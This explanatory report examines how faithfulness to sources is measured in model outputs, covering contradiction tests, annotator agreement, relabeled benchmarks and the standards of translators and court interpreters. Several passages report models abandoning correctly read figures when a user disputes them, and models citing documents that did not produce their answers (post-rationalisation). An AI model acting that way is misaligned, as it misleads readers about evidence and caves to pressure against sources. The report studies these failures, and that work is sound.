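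These rewards include a judgement about which mistakes are worse. When the source contains the answer, they penalise a wrong answer less than an unnecessary "I don't know". That may suit a quiz, but a hospital would probably want the opposite, since a nurse who gets no answer can go back to the letter.

### When sources contradict each other

FaithEval includes 1,500 questions with documents that disagree. In one, the first document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker, and the second calls it William Shakespeare. The prompt tells the model to answer "conflict" if it finds more than one answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so 89.35% of the time on average, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models only 5.8%.

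Telling a model to look out for contradictions can make it worse at ordinary questions. When Ming and colleagues added this instruction to questions whose documents did not conflict, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

These results are two years old, and newer scores are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues still use FaithEval's unanswerable and conflicting questions, but not the ones about false science. They combine those results with results from four other tests into a "factuality" score, which was 71.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 68.3% for GPT-5.4. One of the other tests measures what a model can recall without any source, so a model could raise its score by recalling more facts without getting better at detecting contradictions.

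A one-word answer such as "conflict" is easy to grade but not very useful. If the doctor's letter puts the blood test on Thursday and an appointment list puts it on Friday, the reader needs both dates and where each came from. A model may reasonably prefer one document if the documents themselves show which is right, for instance because one is a dated correction of the other. If the model can tell only from memory, as with the tiger, it can report both names and add which one is in the novel.

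The user can also contradict the source. Perez put a false claim about the neighbourhood in each test conversation to see whether the model would keep to the supplied figures, which refuted the claim. Across 16 model configurations and three cities, with ten runs of each case, resistance to the false claims depended more on a model's family and generation than on its size. Resistance was also partly separate from skill at reading the figures, so a model can report a number correctly and still abandon it when the user disputes it.

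### Using a source or only agreeing with it

A model can also give an answer that matches its source without having used the source. Suppose it receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and replies "Berlin" with a citation to that document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have answered from memory and then looked for a document that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case post-rationalisation. The three standards in this report can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because they compare an output with a source and the output is the same in both.

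Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. This suggests testing a citation by changing the relevant part of the document. The model should then either change its claim or reach the same claim another way, such as from a different document. If it reaches the claim from memory, it should cite nothing or say that the claim came from memory.

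They tested a related condition, that a model should not cite irrelevant documents. They took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, and added them to documents that did not support the answers. When they ran the model again, it cited the altered document in 57% of cases if it was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% if it was a random document.

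Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a missing comparison with how often the model would have cited the document anyway. If the model had already cited the document elsewhere in the answer, that rate is 100% by definition. A high figure for such documents therefore means little, which casts doubt on the 55%.

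The problem remained for documents that the model had not cited. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available. Citations moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web.

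The added words arguably make the plot summary somewhat relevant to the question. The test also shows only that the citation depends on the wording, so the model may still have taken the answer from the article about Ledger. But a reader who follows the new citation will find almost nothing to support the answer.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using such rewards. Two performed about as well as the original overall, and the third was slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

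For a single answer, it may not matter whether the model used the source or its memory, because the reader has the evidence as long as the cited passage supports the claim. It matters once the source changes. For example, a company's assistant might be set up to answer questions about a public tax rule from the company's handbook, using a model that also remembers the rule from training. The answers match the handbook until the rule changes and someone updates the page. An assistant that reads the page will then give the new rule, while one that relies on memory may give the old rule and cite the page that contradicts it.

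Someone can check for this in advance by changing a fact in a test copy of the source and running the model again. This is also the best reason for FaithEval to use an article claiming that wood is magnetic, because a false article can reveal whether the model used the article at all, which a true one often can't. The check is less necessary for Mr Ortiz's letter, because a model is unlikely to have learned a private patient's temperature from anywhere else.

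## How far do human annotators agree on what is faithful?

Researchers measure faithfulness error rates using annotators who follow written guidelines, or judge models whose labels they have compared with people's. If two careful annotators label the same sentence differently, the measured error rate depends partly on who did the labeling.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 sentences:

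| | Second annotator: faithful | Second annotator: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: faithful | 85 | 5 |
| First annotator: unfaithful | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 sentences, but much of that could be luck. Each of them calls 90% of the sentences faithful. Two people who picked labels at random at that rate would both say "faithful" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the sentences and both say "unfaithful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the share of the remaining 18 percentage points that the annotators' agreement covers:

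> κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. The low figure here reflects a real problem for anyone looking for errors, because both annotators objected to only 5 of the 15 sentences that at least one of them objected to.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If both annotators had called the same 45 sentences faithful and the same 45 unfaithful, and disagreed on the other 10, with each calling 5 of them faithful, they would still agree on 90%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.80. This makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. Studies with more than two annotators often use Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

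### Disagreement about entailment

Annotators have long disagreed about a simpler task, judging whether one short text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had 50 people judge each pair of texts on a scale. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (Elazar, Basmov and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster of answers, whereas carelessness alone should scatter answers around one value. One group might see an entailment, for example, where another saw neither entailment nor contradiction. Many of these disagreements persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings or varied the amount of context.

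Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. It includes 3,113 pairs of texts on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they blocked anyone whose accuracy on hidden, clear-cut pairs fell below 75%. The new majority answer differed from the old one for 25% of the pairs from one older dataset and 32% of those from another. Because they had picked disputed pairs, these changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full datasets.

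*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined 450 pairs from ChaosNLI and 60 others to find out why people had disagreed. The table gives the votes for five ChaosNLI pairs, with some texts shortened.

| First text | Second text | Entailed | Neither | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | 7 | 93 | 0 |
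| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| "It's absurd but I can't help it." Sir James nodded. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 63 | 35 | 2 |
| 58% of the company's hospital beds lie empty. | 58% of the beds are empty, said the report. | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Windsurfing equipment can be hired in Tel Aviv. | It can be hired there all year round. | 7 | 93 | 0 |

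The original annotators voted three to two that the woman with the headphones was listening to music. A larger group decided the opposite, but a hundred people remained divided on the question about the parachute.

Sir James's nod makes it likely, but not certain, that he agrees. Inferences like this were the most common source of disagreement. They were the only source in 29% of the pairs in Jiang and de Marneffe's main sample. Vague or ambiguous words were the only source in another 17%. In 12%, the difficulty was whether the two texts were about the same person or event.

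In the last two rows, the second text adds something to the first. Nearly everyone accepted "said the report", although the first text mentions no report, and nearly everyone rejected "all year round". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers accept an addition when it isn't the main point of the sentence. They also point out that a summary with an invented "said the report" would be inaccurate, so 97 out of 100 people can agree on an answer that a strict reading rules out.

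Elazar and colleagues found low agreement on sentences that leave an action unstated. In one, a young man "finished his case", and annotators had to decide whether he had finished *pleading* his case. Three annotators gave three different answers. Someone who pictures a lawyer will probably say yes, and someone who pictures a man packing a briefcase will say no. Agreement on 76 such pairs, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in earlier projects that used similar methods. The researchers labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed no better. They suspect that people who have pictured one situation find it hard to imagine another.

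### Disagreement about faithfulness

Trained annotators can do considerably better than that when they check an output against a source. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators apply the "according to" test and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 for news summaries, and 0.76 and 0.79 for two sets of conversational answers. For the summaries, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, so correcting for chance makes a large difference here too.

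Two of the researchers also labelled 50 summaries and 50 answers. The annotators agreed with the researchers less than with each other, with an alpha of 0.61 for the summaries and 0.54 for the answers. On whether a summary was understandable, the alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. The researchers tended to be stricter, so evidently the members of a trained team can agree with each other because they are lenient in the same way.

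*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used harder material, collecting 660 summaries by ten models and favouring source passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about. The 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, could mark part of a summary as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable", and anything unmarked counted as consistent with the source. A benign hallucination is one supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, "such that a reader finds it acceptable or welcomed". A questionable one may or may not be a hallucination, "depending on whom you ask".

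For the consistent and unwanted classes alone, alpha was 0.748. It fell to 0.679 when Bao and colleagues grouped benign with consistent, and to 0.58 when they also made "questionable" a separate class. They calculated these figures after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

Both new labels are vague because an annotator can't look up people's reactions in the source. Ding and colleagues also objected that "benign" was vague. Bao and colleagues concede that agreement on the two new labels is low and that they need a better set of categories.

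Fiction seems to be harder still. *STORYSUMM* (2024) compares several procedures for checking summaries of short stories. In one unfaithful summary, the narrator makes a trade for 15 silver coins, but in the story it is 3. Annotators in two of the procedures, one of which used experts, had a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4, probably in part because they labelled whole summaries. Both procedures caught 93% of the easy unfaithful summaries but fewer of the hard ones. A summary that passes one check may therefore still contain an error that another group of annotators would find.

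### One label for a whole summary

Most datasets for testing faithfulness assume that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But they usually contain only one label per summary, so nobody can tell whether the annotators applied that rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether annotators pass a summary if most of it is right.

Five judge models labeled every sentence in four datasets as 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful. The labels for each summary were then combined by taking either their minimum or their average. For a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence, the minimum is 0, which is the verdict under the all-or-nothing rule, and the average is 0.67, which gives partial credit.

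If annotators follow the rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum always equals the human label, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. The average must correlate less well. For summaries of M sentences, each of which has an independent probability p of being faithful, its correlation with the label of a strict annotator is:

> √( M·p^(M−1) ÷ (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)) )

With three sentences and p = 0.9, this is about 0.95. If the average still correlates at least as well as the minimum, the annotators cannot have been following the rule.

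A judge's mistakes distort the minimum more than the average. One false alarm on a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the average only to 0.67. A poor judge could therefore make strict annotators look lenient. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated that, to do so, a judge would have to mislabel at least 17.5% of sentences on the dataset AggreFact-CNN and at least 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two datasets, no error rate below 50% would be enough. They then checked the judges against hand labels for sentences from 100 summaries. Every judge's error rate was below these limits, although the weakest judge mislabeled 28.6% of sentences on AggreFact-Other.

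The correlations below are for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Dataset | Minimum | Average | Judges for which the average did better | Suspicious summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
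| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

A summary is "suspicious" if it was labelled faithful but all five judges flagged at least one sentence in it. The percentages are shares of all summaries labelled faithful. The researchers reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries per dataset and agreed with the judges about most of the sentences all five had flagged.

Several of the differences in correlation are small compared with the sampling error, which is about 0.01 for HaluEval but mostly between 0.06 and 0.10 for the other datasets. But a small difference doesn't rule out that annotators were averaging. In a simulation with a perfect judge, the average's correlation was only 0.03 higher on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

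HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the two datasets with the most consistent results, are also the least suitable for this question. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists HaluEval among the benchmarks without human-verified labels, because HaluEval's makers prompted a model to hallucinate. Wrong labels in HaluEval are still a problem for anyone who uses it, but they are poor evidence of how annotators think. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences in the hand-checked sample were fragments or unclear. Only about 4% of the sampled outputs mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, whereas the judges put that share at 47%. The two ways of combining labels can differ only for mixed outputs.

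Zhang, Feng and Zhou ran a further test that avoids some of these problems. They took two datasets in which people had labelled single sentences, and had the judges label the smaller claims within each sentence. The average again matched the human labels better, for every judge on both datasets, and a manual check found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had accepted. The researchers did all the manual checking themselves, without seeing the judges' labels.

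Annotators could produce this pattern without giving partial credit. Suppose an annotator follows the all-or-nothing rule but notices each unfaithful sentence only half the time. A summary with one such sentence will pass 50% of the time, and one with three will pass 12.5%. The labels will then roughly follow the share of faithful sentences, as if the annotator had given partial credit.

Human labels can mislead people who choose between judge models. Researchers usually rank judges by how well they match those labels. If annotators mark a text as faithful despite a single error, a judge that does the same will rank above one that catches the error.

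### Looking at the labels again

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval, were faithful to their sources. Each model explained its judgment and quoted the first unsupported words it found. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the two researchers sided with the models in 71% of cases for QAGS-C and 87% for SummEval.

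Across both datasets, when the models found an error in a summary labelled faithful, the final verdict agreed with them in 43 of 44 cases. When they found nothing wrong with a summary labelled unfaithful, it agreed with them in only 27 of 40. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if three experts all gave it the top score for consistency, so all three had apparently missed many of the errors the models found.

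The procedure favoured the models, though. The adjudicators read the models' reasons but had only labels from the original annotators, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided, and the two models each had a vote. The study is good evidence that people miss errors they accept once someone points them out, but weaker evidence that the models were right whenever they won.

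In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo and colleagues (2025) used four models to look for doubtful items among 1,749 from benchmarks for checking claims against sources. The researchers inspected 344 by hand and judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, together about 16% of the whole collection. Their agreement with one another at this stage was only 52.4%. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items into a separate set, which left 1,590 items in a dataset called ClearFacts. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a model for checking claims, uses ClearFacts as its main test, so its headline score excludes the items that Seo and colleagues judged ambiguous.

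### Four causes and their remedies

Annotators may disagree because one overlooked something, the language is ambiguous, they know different things, or they apply different standards. The usual remedies work for only some of these causes.

| Cause | More training | Finer units | Clearer guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Helps somewhat | Help most | Help little |
| Ambiguous language | Helps people notice both readings | Can make it worse | Can provide a label for it |
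| Background knowledge | Helps only if it covers the subject | Only show where it matters | Can require evidence |
| Different standards | Helps once there is one standard to teach | Don't help | Remove most of it |

Training reduces oversights but leaves many. Chen and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training for a benchmark with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The annotators labelled each sentence of an answer separately. In the first stage, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, the researchers added two more annotators, and then another two if necessary. The strictest sentence label then decided the verdict on the whole answer, so annotators didn't have to apply the all-or-nothing rule themselves.

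Careful readers can disagree about whether a summary is faithful when its wording is ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary in which Angela Merkel makes a remark about Europe "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if this means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on the climate, but unfaithful if it means that Trump had commented on both.

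Koupaee and colleagues defined 16 types of ambiguity and had linguists look for them in 770 sentences from meeting summaries. They found 131 ambiguous sentences, or 17%. Cohen's kappa was about 0.73, but it measures agreement on whether a sentence is ambiguous, not whether it is faithful. Two experts had also already reviewed and finalised the labels. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, models' faithfulness labels matched the human labels more closely.

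The source can be ambiguous too. The letter about Mr Ortiz reads "Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping, but most of his symptoms remain." The second half could be the letter writer's own observation or part of what Dr Lee thinks, so annotators could reasonably disagree about a summary in which Dr Lee reports that most of the symptoms remain. They can mark such a sentence as ambiguous if the guidelines allow it, but they can't learn from the guidelines what the writer meant. Splitting the letter into smaller pieces would only remove context that might help.

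Background knowledge can affect whether annotators judge an answer faithful. In Rashkin and colleagues' comparison of annotators with experts, one answer said that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the source passage called its founder only "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts did not. Anyone who knows the musician may fill in the first name without noticing. In a pilot by Bao and colleagues, annotators didn't know the European sports terms in many passages. The researchers dropped those passages, which improves agreement but leaves summaries of European sport out of the dataset. Hiring annotators who know the sports would avoid that gap, and guidelines can require a source for any outside fact, as VeriGray's did.

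Disagreement caused by different standards is the easiest to remove. For "He had a fever on Monday", the guidelines need only specify whether annotators may use medical knowledge. Some of the sentences that Koupaee and colleagues call ambiguous also seem to belong here. In one of their examples, a boy's parents rescue him from a pit in the source, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". The wording is clear, but annotators disagree about how much a summary may infer. Such inferences make up 29% of their ambiguous cases.

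### Is disagreement worth keeping?

Some researchers regard disagreement between annotators as information about the text. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue that a system should first detect ambiguity, then write out each plausible reading and judge it separately. They limit this argument to disagreement caused by ambiguity in the texts. They attribute other disagreement to gaps in the guidelines, which call for better guidelines, and to annotator errors, such as accepting a sentence because it shares many words with the source. They acknowledge that there is no established method for telling these kinds of disagreement apart.

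The case for tighter procedures is also strong. Discussion greatly raised agreement among Bao and colleagues' annotators, who were allowed to keep their original labels if they were confident. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, adjudicators confirmed nearly every error that both models flagged. A dataset that treated all of those original labels as legitimate opinions would preserve mistakes.

But higher agreement is not always an improvement, because it can also come from researchers discarding difficult items or annotators sharing a blind spot, as with "said the report". Discussion may be the best available way to tell oversights from real differences in interpretation. A person who has overlooked a wrong date will usually admit it, while two people who read the Merkel sentence differently may each see the other's point and still not settle on one answer. The disagreement that remains after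 discussion is the part worth keeping, and keeping it requires a dataset to include each annotator's label and reason. Most of the datasets in *Averaging Bias* offer only one label per summary.

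## What do translators and interpreters owe the source?

People who check summaries often have no agreed rule about additions, tone or emphasis. Translators, who work with written texts, have argued about these matters since at least the eighteenth century. Interpreters, who translate live speech, can face binding rules about them.

### One kiss, three theories

In the letter to the Romans, Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". Readers who never kiss in greeting may find a literal translation puzzling or take the kiss as romantic. How a translator should handle this depends on their theory of translation.

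The linguist Eugene Nida, in *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), distinguished two ways a translation can be equivalent to its source. Formal equivalence keeps the source's form as well as its content, translating nouns as nouns, sentences as sentences and idioms more or less word for word. The translator writes "holy kiss" and explains in a footnote that this was a customary greeting. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had. Nida's example is J. B. Phillips's translation of the same phrase, "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Its readers know what to do but don't learn that early Christians greeted each other with a kiss.

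Translating Paul's "kiss" as "handshake" fails the entailment standard, because a kiss doesn't imply a handshake. It could pass the intent standard if Paul cared about the warmth of the greeting rather than its form.

Dynamic equivalence has limits. Nida accepted "get ready in your thinking" for "gird up the loins of your mind", because readers might take the literal wording to mean putting a belt around the hips of their thoughts. But he rejected "mentally distressed" for "demon possessed", because it falsifies how people at the time saw the world. A dynamic translation must also keep the author's sarcasm and irony. Translators don't always know how the first readers reacted. Some argue that the New Testament should sound like street talk because its authors used everyday Greek. Nida replied that many of its messages were for congregations, who would have known expressions such as "Maranatha"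 that a passer-by would not.

Formal equivalence is close to the no-addition standard, and its practitioners long ago found a way to label additions. The King James Bible italicizes words that the translators added so that a sentence would make sense.

The German scholar Hans Vermeer thought that neither kind of equivalence could be the general rule. In a 1989 essay that Venuti reprints in *The Translation Studies Reader* (2012), Vermeer argued that a translator should first ask what the translation is for. The theory takes its name from *skopos*, the Greek word for aim or purpose. Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, which first appeared in German in 1984, write its main rule as a formula, in which Trl. is the translation and Sk its purpose:

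> Trl. = f(Sk)

Reiß and Vermeer's rules set an order of priority, though a translator can't derive a translation from them. A translation must first serve its purpose, then make sense to its readers, and only then match the source. Reiß and Vermeer accept the consequence that in translation "the end justifies the means".

They illustrate this with a German death notice. If English readers want to know what such notices are like, the translator should keep the elaborate German wording. If the aim is to tell people in Britain that someone has died, the translator should write a conventional British notice. Similarly, a history of early Christian worship needs the kiss, while a leaflet for a modern congregation may need the handshake. Vermeer also considered close imitation of the source a legitimate purpose, if somebody wants it, so he didn't think translators must always adapt a text to its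 new readers.

*With a holy kiss*, on tips.translation.bible, shows that Bible translators render the phrase differently for different readers. The Pökoot version has "greet warmly" because its speakers find public kissing between men unacceptable. The Pitjantjatjara version keeps the hugging and kissing and adds a footnote about the custom "in that place". The Tsafiki translators first wrote "greet in a friendly way" because their readers knew kissing only as something lovers do. After those readers had more contact with Hispanic culture, a revision changed it to "kiss on the face".

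If the purpose decides everything, a client could order a translation that reverses the author's meaning. In *Function plus Loyalty*, Christiane Nord (2007), who later translated Reiß and Vermeer's book into English, quotes a critic who complained that the theory produces "mercenary experts". She responded by keeping the purpose rule but limiting it with a duty of loyalty to the author, the client and the reader. Nord distinguishes fidelity, which is a similarity between two texts, from loyalty, which is a responsibility to people, who expect the translator not to betray them.

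Loyalty to the author means not turning what the author meant into its opposite. Loyalty to readers lets a translator break their expectations, but an earlier abstract by Nord describes a duty not to deceive them by doing so without telling them. The German New Testament that Nord produced with the theologian Klaus Berger keeps "holy kiss" and adds a note that Christians may have used the kiss to pass on the Holy Spirit. Changing the kiss to a handshake could also be loyal if a preface explained that the translator had replaced ancient customs with modern ones.

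Berger and Nord translated much more freely elsewhere. The Greek word *porneia* covers prostitution, adultery, incest and more, and many translators use "fornication" throughout. Nord argues that this is faithful to the surface of the text but disloyal to Paul, because modern readers will misunderstand his appeal. Berger and Nord instead chose a different word for each context, including "sex scandal" for a man who slept with his mother. One reviewer called the modern wording "completely idiotic". Nord considers the criticism unjustified because the preface explained the method.

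That defence works only for people who read prefaces. Nord also admits that a translator can respect an author's intentions only as far as scholars can reconstruct them. For instance, a verse in John's gospel can mean either that the darkness did not understand the light or that it did not overcome it. Berger and Nord chose the hopeful reading, partly because an author trying to win followers would be unlikely to begin by telling them the cause was hopeless. Their argument is reasonable, but someone who reads only the verse will take the translators' conclusion for John's own words.

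### A will with an ink blot

Vermeer's last example is wordplay from an old French textbook. A will leaves money to two nephews, but somebody folded it while the ink was wet, so a mark in one word could be an apostrophe or a blot. If it is a blot, the word is *deux*, "two", and each nephew gets 200,000 francs, but if it is an apostrophe, the word is *d'eux*, "of them", and each gets only 100,000.

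If a German court has to decide the case, Vermeer would have the translator explain both readings in a note. If the story is a minor incident in a novel, a note would interrupt it, so the translator could instead invent a similar puzzle, such as a sum of "2000,00 francs" with a doubtful comma, so that it could be read as 2,000 or 200,000. This keeps a puzzle for the novel's readers but changes the figures in the will, which would be a serious error in a court document.

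A translation for the court is what Nord (2018), in *A functional typology of translation*, calls documentary, meaning that it documents how the original author communicated with the original audience. Like a claim that begins "according to the will", it reports the text and leaves the reader to decide what follows from it.

Nord thought that loyalty to New Testament readers without theological training meant choosing one interpretation of an ambiguous passage and defending it in a footnote, because those readers could not choose for themselves. That advice would not suit the judge, whose job is to make that choice. A translator who resolved the ambiguity would in effect decide the case. A model that summarises an ambiguous document for an expert should likewise give both readings. It might choose one for a member of the public, but only if it also mentions the other, because its choice may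 be wrong.

### Under oath

The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require a complete and accurate interpretation "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written". Interpreters must preserve "the level of language used" and may not explain anything. The Standards bind every contract interpreter in the federal courts, certified or not, according to the courts' *Federal Court Interpreters Reference Card*.

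The ban covers more than facts. If a witness says "nope", an interpreter who renders it as "I did not" raises the level of language, even though the answer is still no. The Standards don't mention hesitations or mistakes by name, but an interpreter who tidied them up would be altering the testimony. If a witness gives an impossible date, the interpreter must repeat it, since it might be the lawyer's best evidence that the witness is unreliable.

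The preamble to the Maine Courts' *Standards of Professional Conduct for Interpreters Providing Services in Judicial Proceedings* (2005) explains such strictness by saying that an interpreter should, as far as possible, put people in the same position as those who face no language barrier. A jury hears an English speaker's answers as they were spoken, so an interpreter who made a Spanish speaker's answers more or less fluent would put that person in a different position from an English speaker who had given the same evidence.

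Under the federal Standards, interpreters must also correct any errors they discover in their own work during the proceeding. If they have any reservation about whether they can do an assignment competently, they must immediately tell the judge or another proper authority. That presumably includes trouble with an unfamiliar dialect or technical term. Asking what a word means is better than guessing, because nobody else in the room may be able to spot a wrong guess.

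These rules don't apply to all interpreters. A glossary from the U.S. Courts contrasts court interpreters with conference interpreters, who adopt the speaker's tone and convictions and "often make necessary adjustments to the speech". Vermeer would say the two jobs have different purposes. A conference audience wants to follow a talk, while a jury has to decide whether to believe a witness.

Medical interpreters, like court interpreters, generally must not add or omit anything, but their professional standards also let them step in when they notice a misunderstanding. Suppose a doctor tells a patient who is fasting for Ramadan to take a tablet with lunch. The interpreter translates the instruction and may then point out that the patient might not eat until sunset. The interpreter has to make clear that this remark is their own, or the doctor will think the patient raised the problem. A court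 interpreter who saw that a witness had misunderstood a question would normally translate the mistaken answer and leave the lawyers to notice. Stepping in is less risky in a clinic because doctor and patient both want the treatment to work, while in court, helping one side to be understood can harm the other.

### What small changes do to a jury

An interpreter who makes a witness sound more polite can change how jurors judge that witness. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) studied how listeners react to testimony given in Spanish and interpreted into English. The Open University describes research of this kind, in experiments with mock jurors. Interpreters sometimes turn a witness's "No" into "No, sir", and the mock jurors viewed witnesses who used such terms more favourably. They also preferred witnesses whose interpreters had made the English more formal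 than the Spanish. They generally rated witnesses as less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter used the passive voice, as in "the glass was dropped" instead of "I dropped the glass".

An interpreter who renders a witness's "No" as "No, sir" makes the witness sound more polite than they were, and the opposing lawyer has no way of knowing that the interpreter added the "sir". An entailment check would pass the change, because "No, sir" follows from "No" as far as the facts of the case go.

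A witness's hesitation can affect the verdict. In the experiment reported in *Well…ah…*, mock jurors heard a prosecution witness who either hedged and hesitated or did not. When the witness spoke Spanish through an interpreter, 47% of jurors convicted if the testimony had no hesitation and 34% if it did. The language of the testimony made no difference to verdicts overall, but the effect of hesitation depended on which language the jurors mainly spoke.

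The experiment varied how the witness spoke and didn't compare careful interpreters with careless ones. But the jury hears the testimony in the interpreter's English, so an interpreter who drops every "I think" and "ah" may make a conviction more likely, and one who hesitates while searching for a word may make it less likely. Yi, Zhang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that procedural fairness depends on interpreters accurately rendering hedges, fillers and other features of a speaker's style.

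### Errors in the emergency department

Errors that matter are easier to identify in medical interpreting, because doctors can judge how an error might have affected the patient. In *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) analysed audio recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families with limited English to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They found 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences.

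| | Visits | Share of errors with potential consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
| Ad hoc interpreter | 27 | 22% |
| No interpreter | 10 | 20% |

An ad hoc interpreter is whoever is available, such as a relative or staff member. By this measure, having one was no better than having no interpreter.

Among the professionals, training mattered but years of experience did not. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the better-trained interpreters' errors could have had consequences, compared with 12% for the others. Since only 20 visits had a professional interpreter, these differences could partly reflect who was on duty for the difficult cases. But the differences are large, and the better-trained group had a lower share of potentially harmful errors in every category studied.

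Most of the errors, even those by untrained people, probably made no difference to the patient, so someone who compared two interpreters by their total errors could prefer the more dangerous one. Counting errors in summaries has the same problem. A wrong day for a hospital visit and a wrong dose each count as one unfaithful claim, and under the all-or-nothing rule a summary with either one fails.

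### Adding and omitting as separate errors

Schemes for scoring written translations record the type and severity of each error. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used scheme, reviewers mark each error in the text, with separate types for "addition", "omission" and "mistranslation". A mistranslation has the wrong content in place of the right content.

A translation, like a paraphrase, should follow from its source, and the source should follow from it. An addition puts something in the translation that doesn't follow from the source, and an omission leaves something in the source that doesn't follow from the translation. A mistranslation usually does both. If a doctor prescribes a tablet twice a day and this is translated as three times a day, the translation contains an instruction the doctor never gave and lacks the one the doctor gave.

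Checking both directions is hard, even for people who know both languages. The annotators who compared paragraphs in two languages for *X-PARADE* had translation experience, but they agreed only moderately on which sentences contained new information, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.53 and 0.66 depending on the languages. For sentences with information that a reader could infer from the other paragraph, alpha was only 0.16 to 0.25. The researchers later reviewed 41 disputed inferences from Spanish and English paragraphs and accepted 29, so annotators had often missed a valid inference that a colleague had seen.

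The researchers had also planned a label for differences in connotation, as between "slender" and "scrawny", but dropped it because such differences were rare and the annotators disagreed about them. Court interpreters have a duty to preserve connotation, which even experienced annotators struggled to label. A translator's changes of tone might be easier to spot, though, because the paragraphs in the study were not translations of each other.

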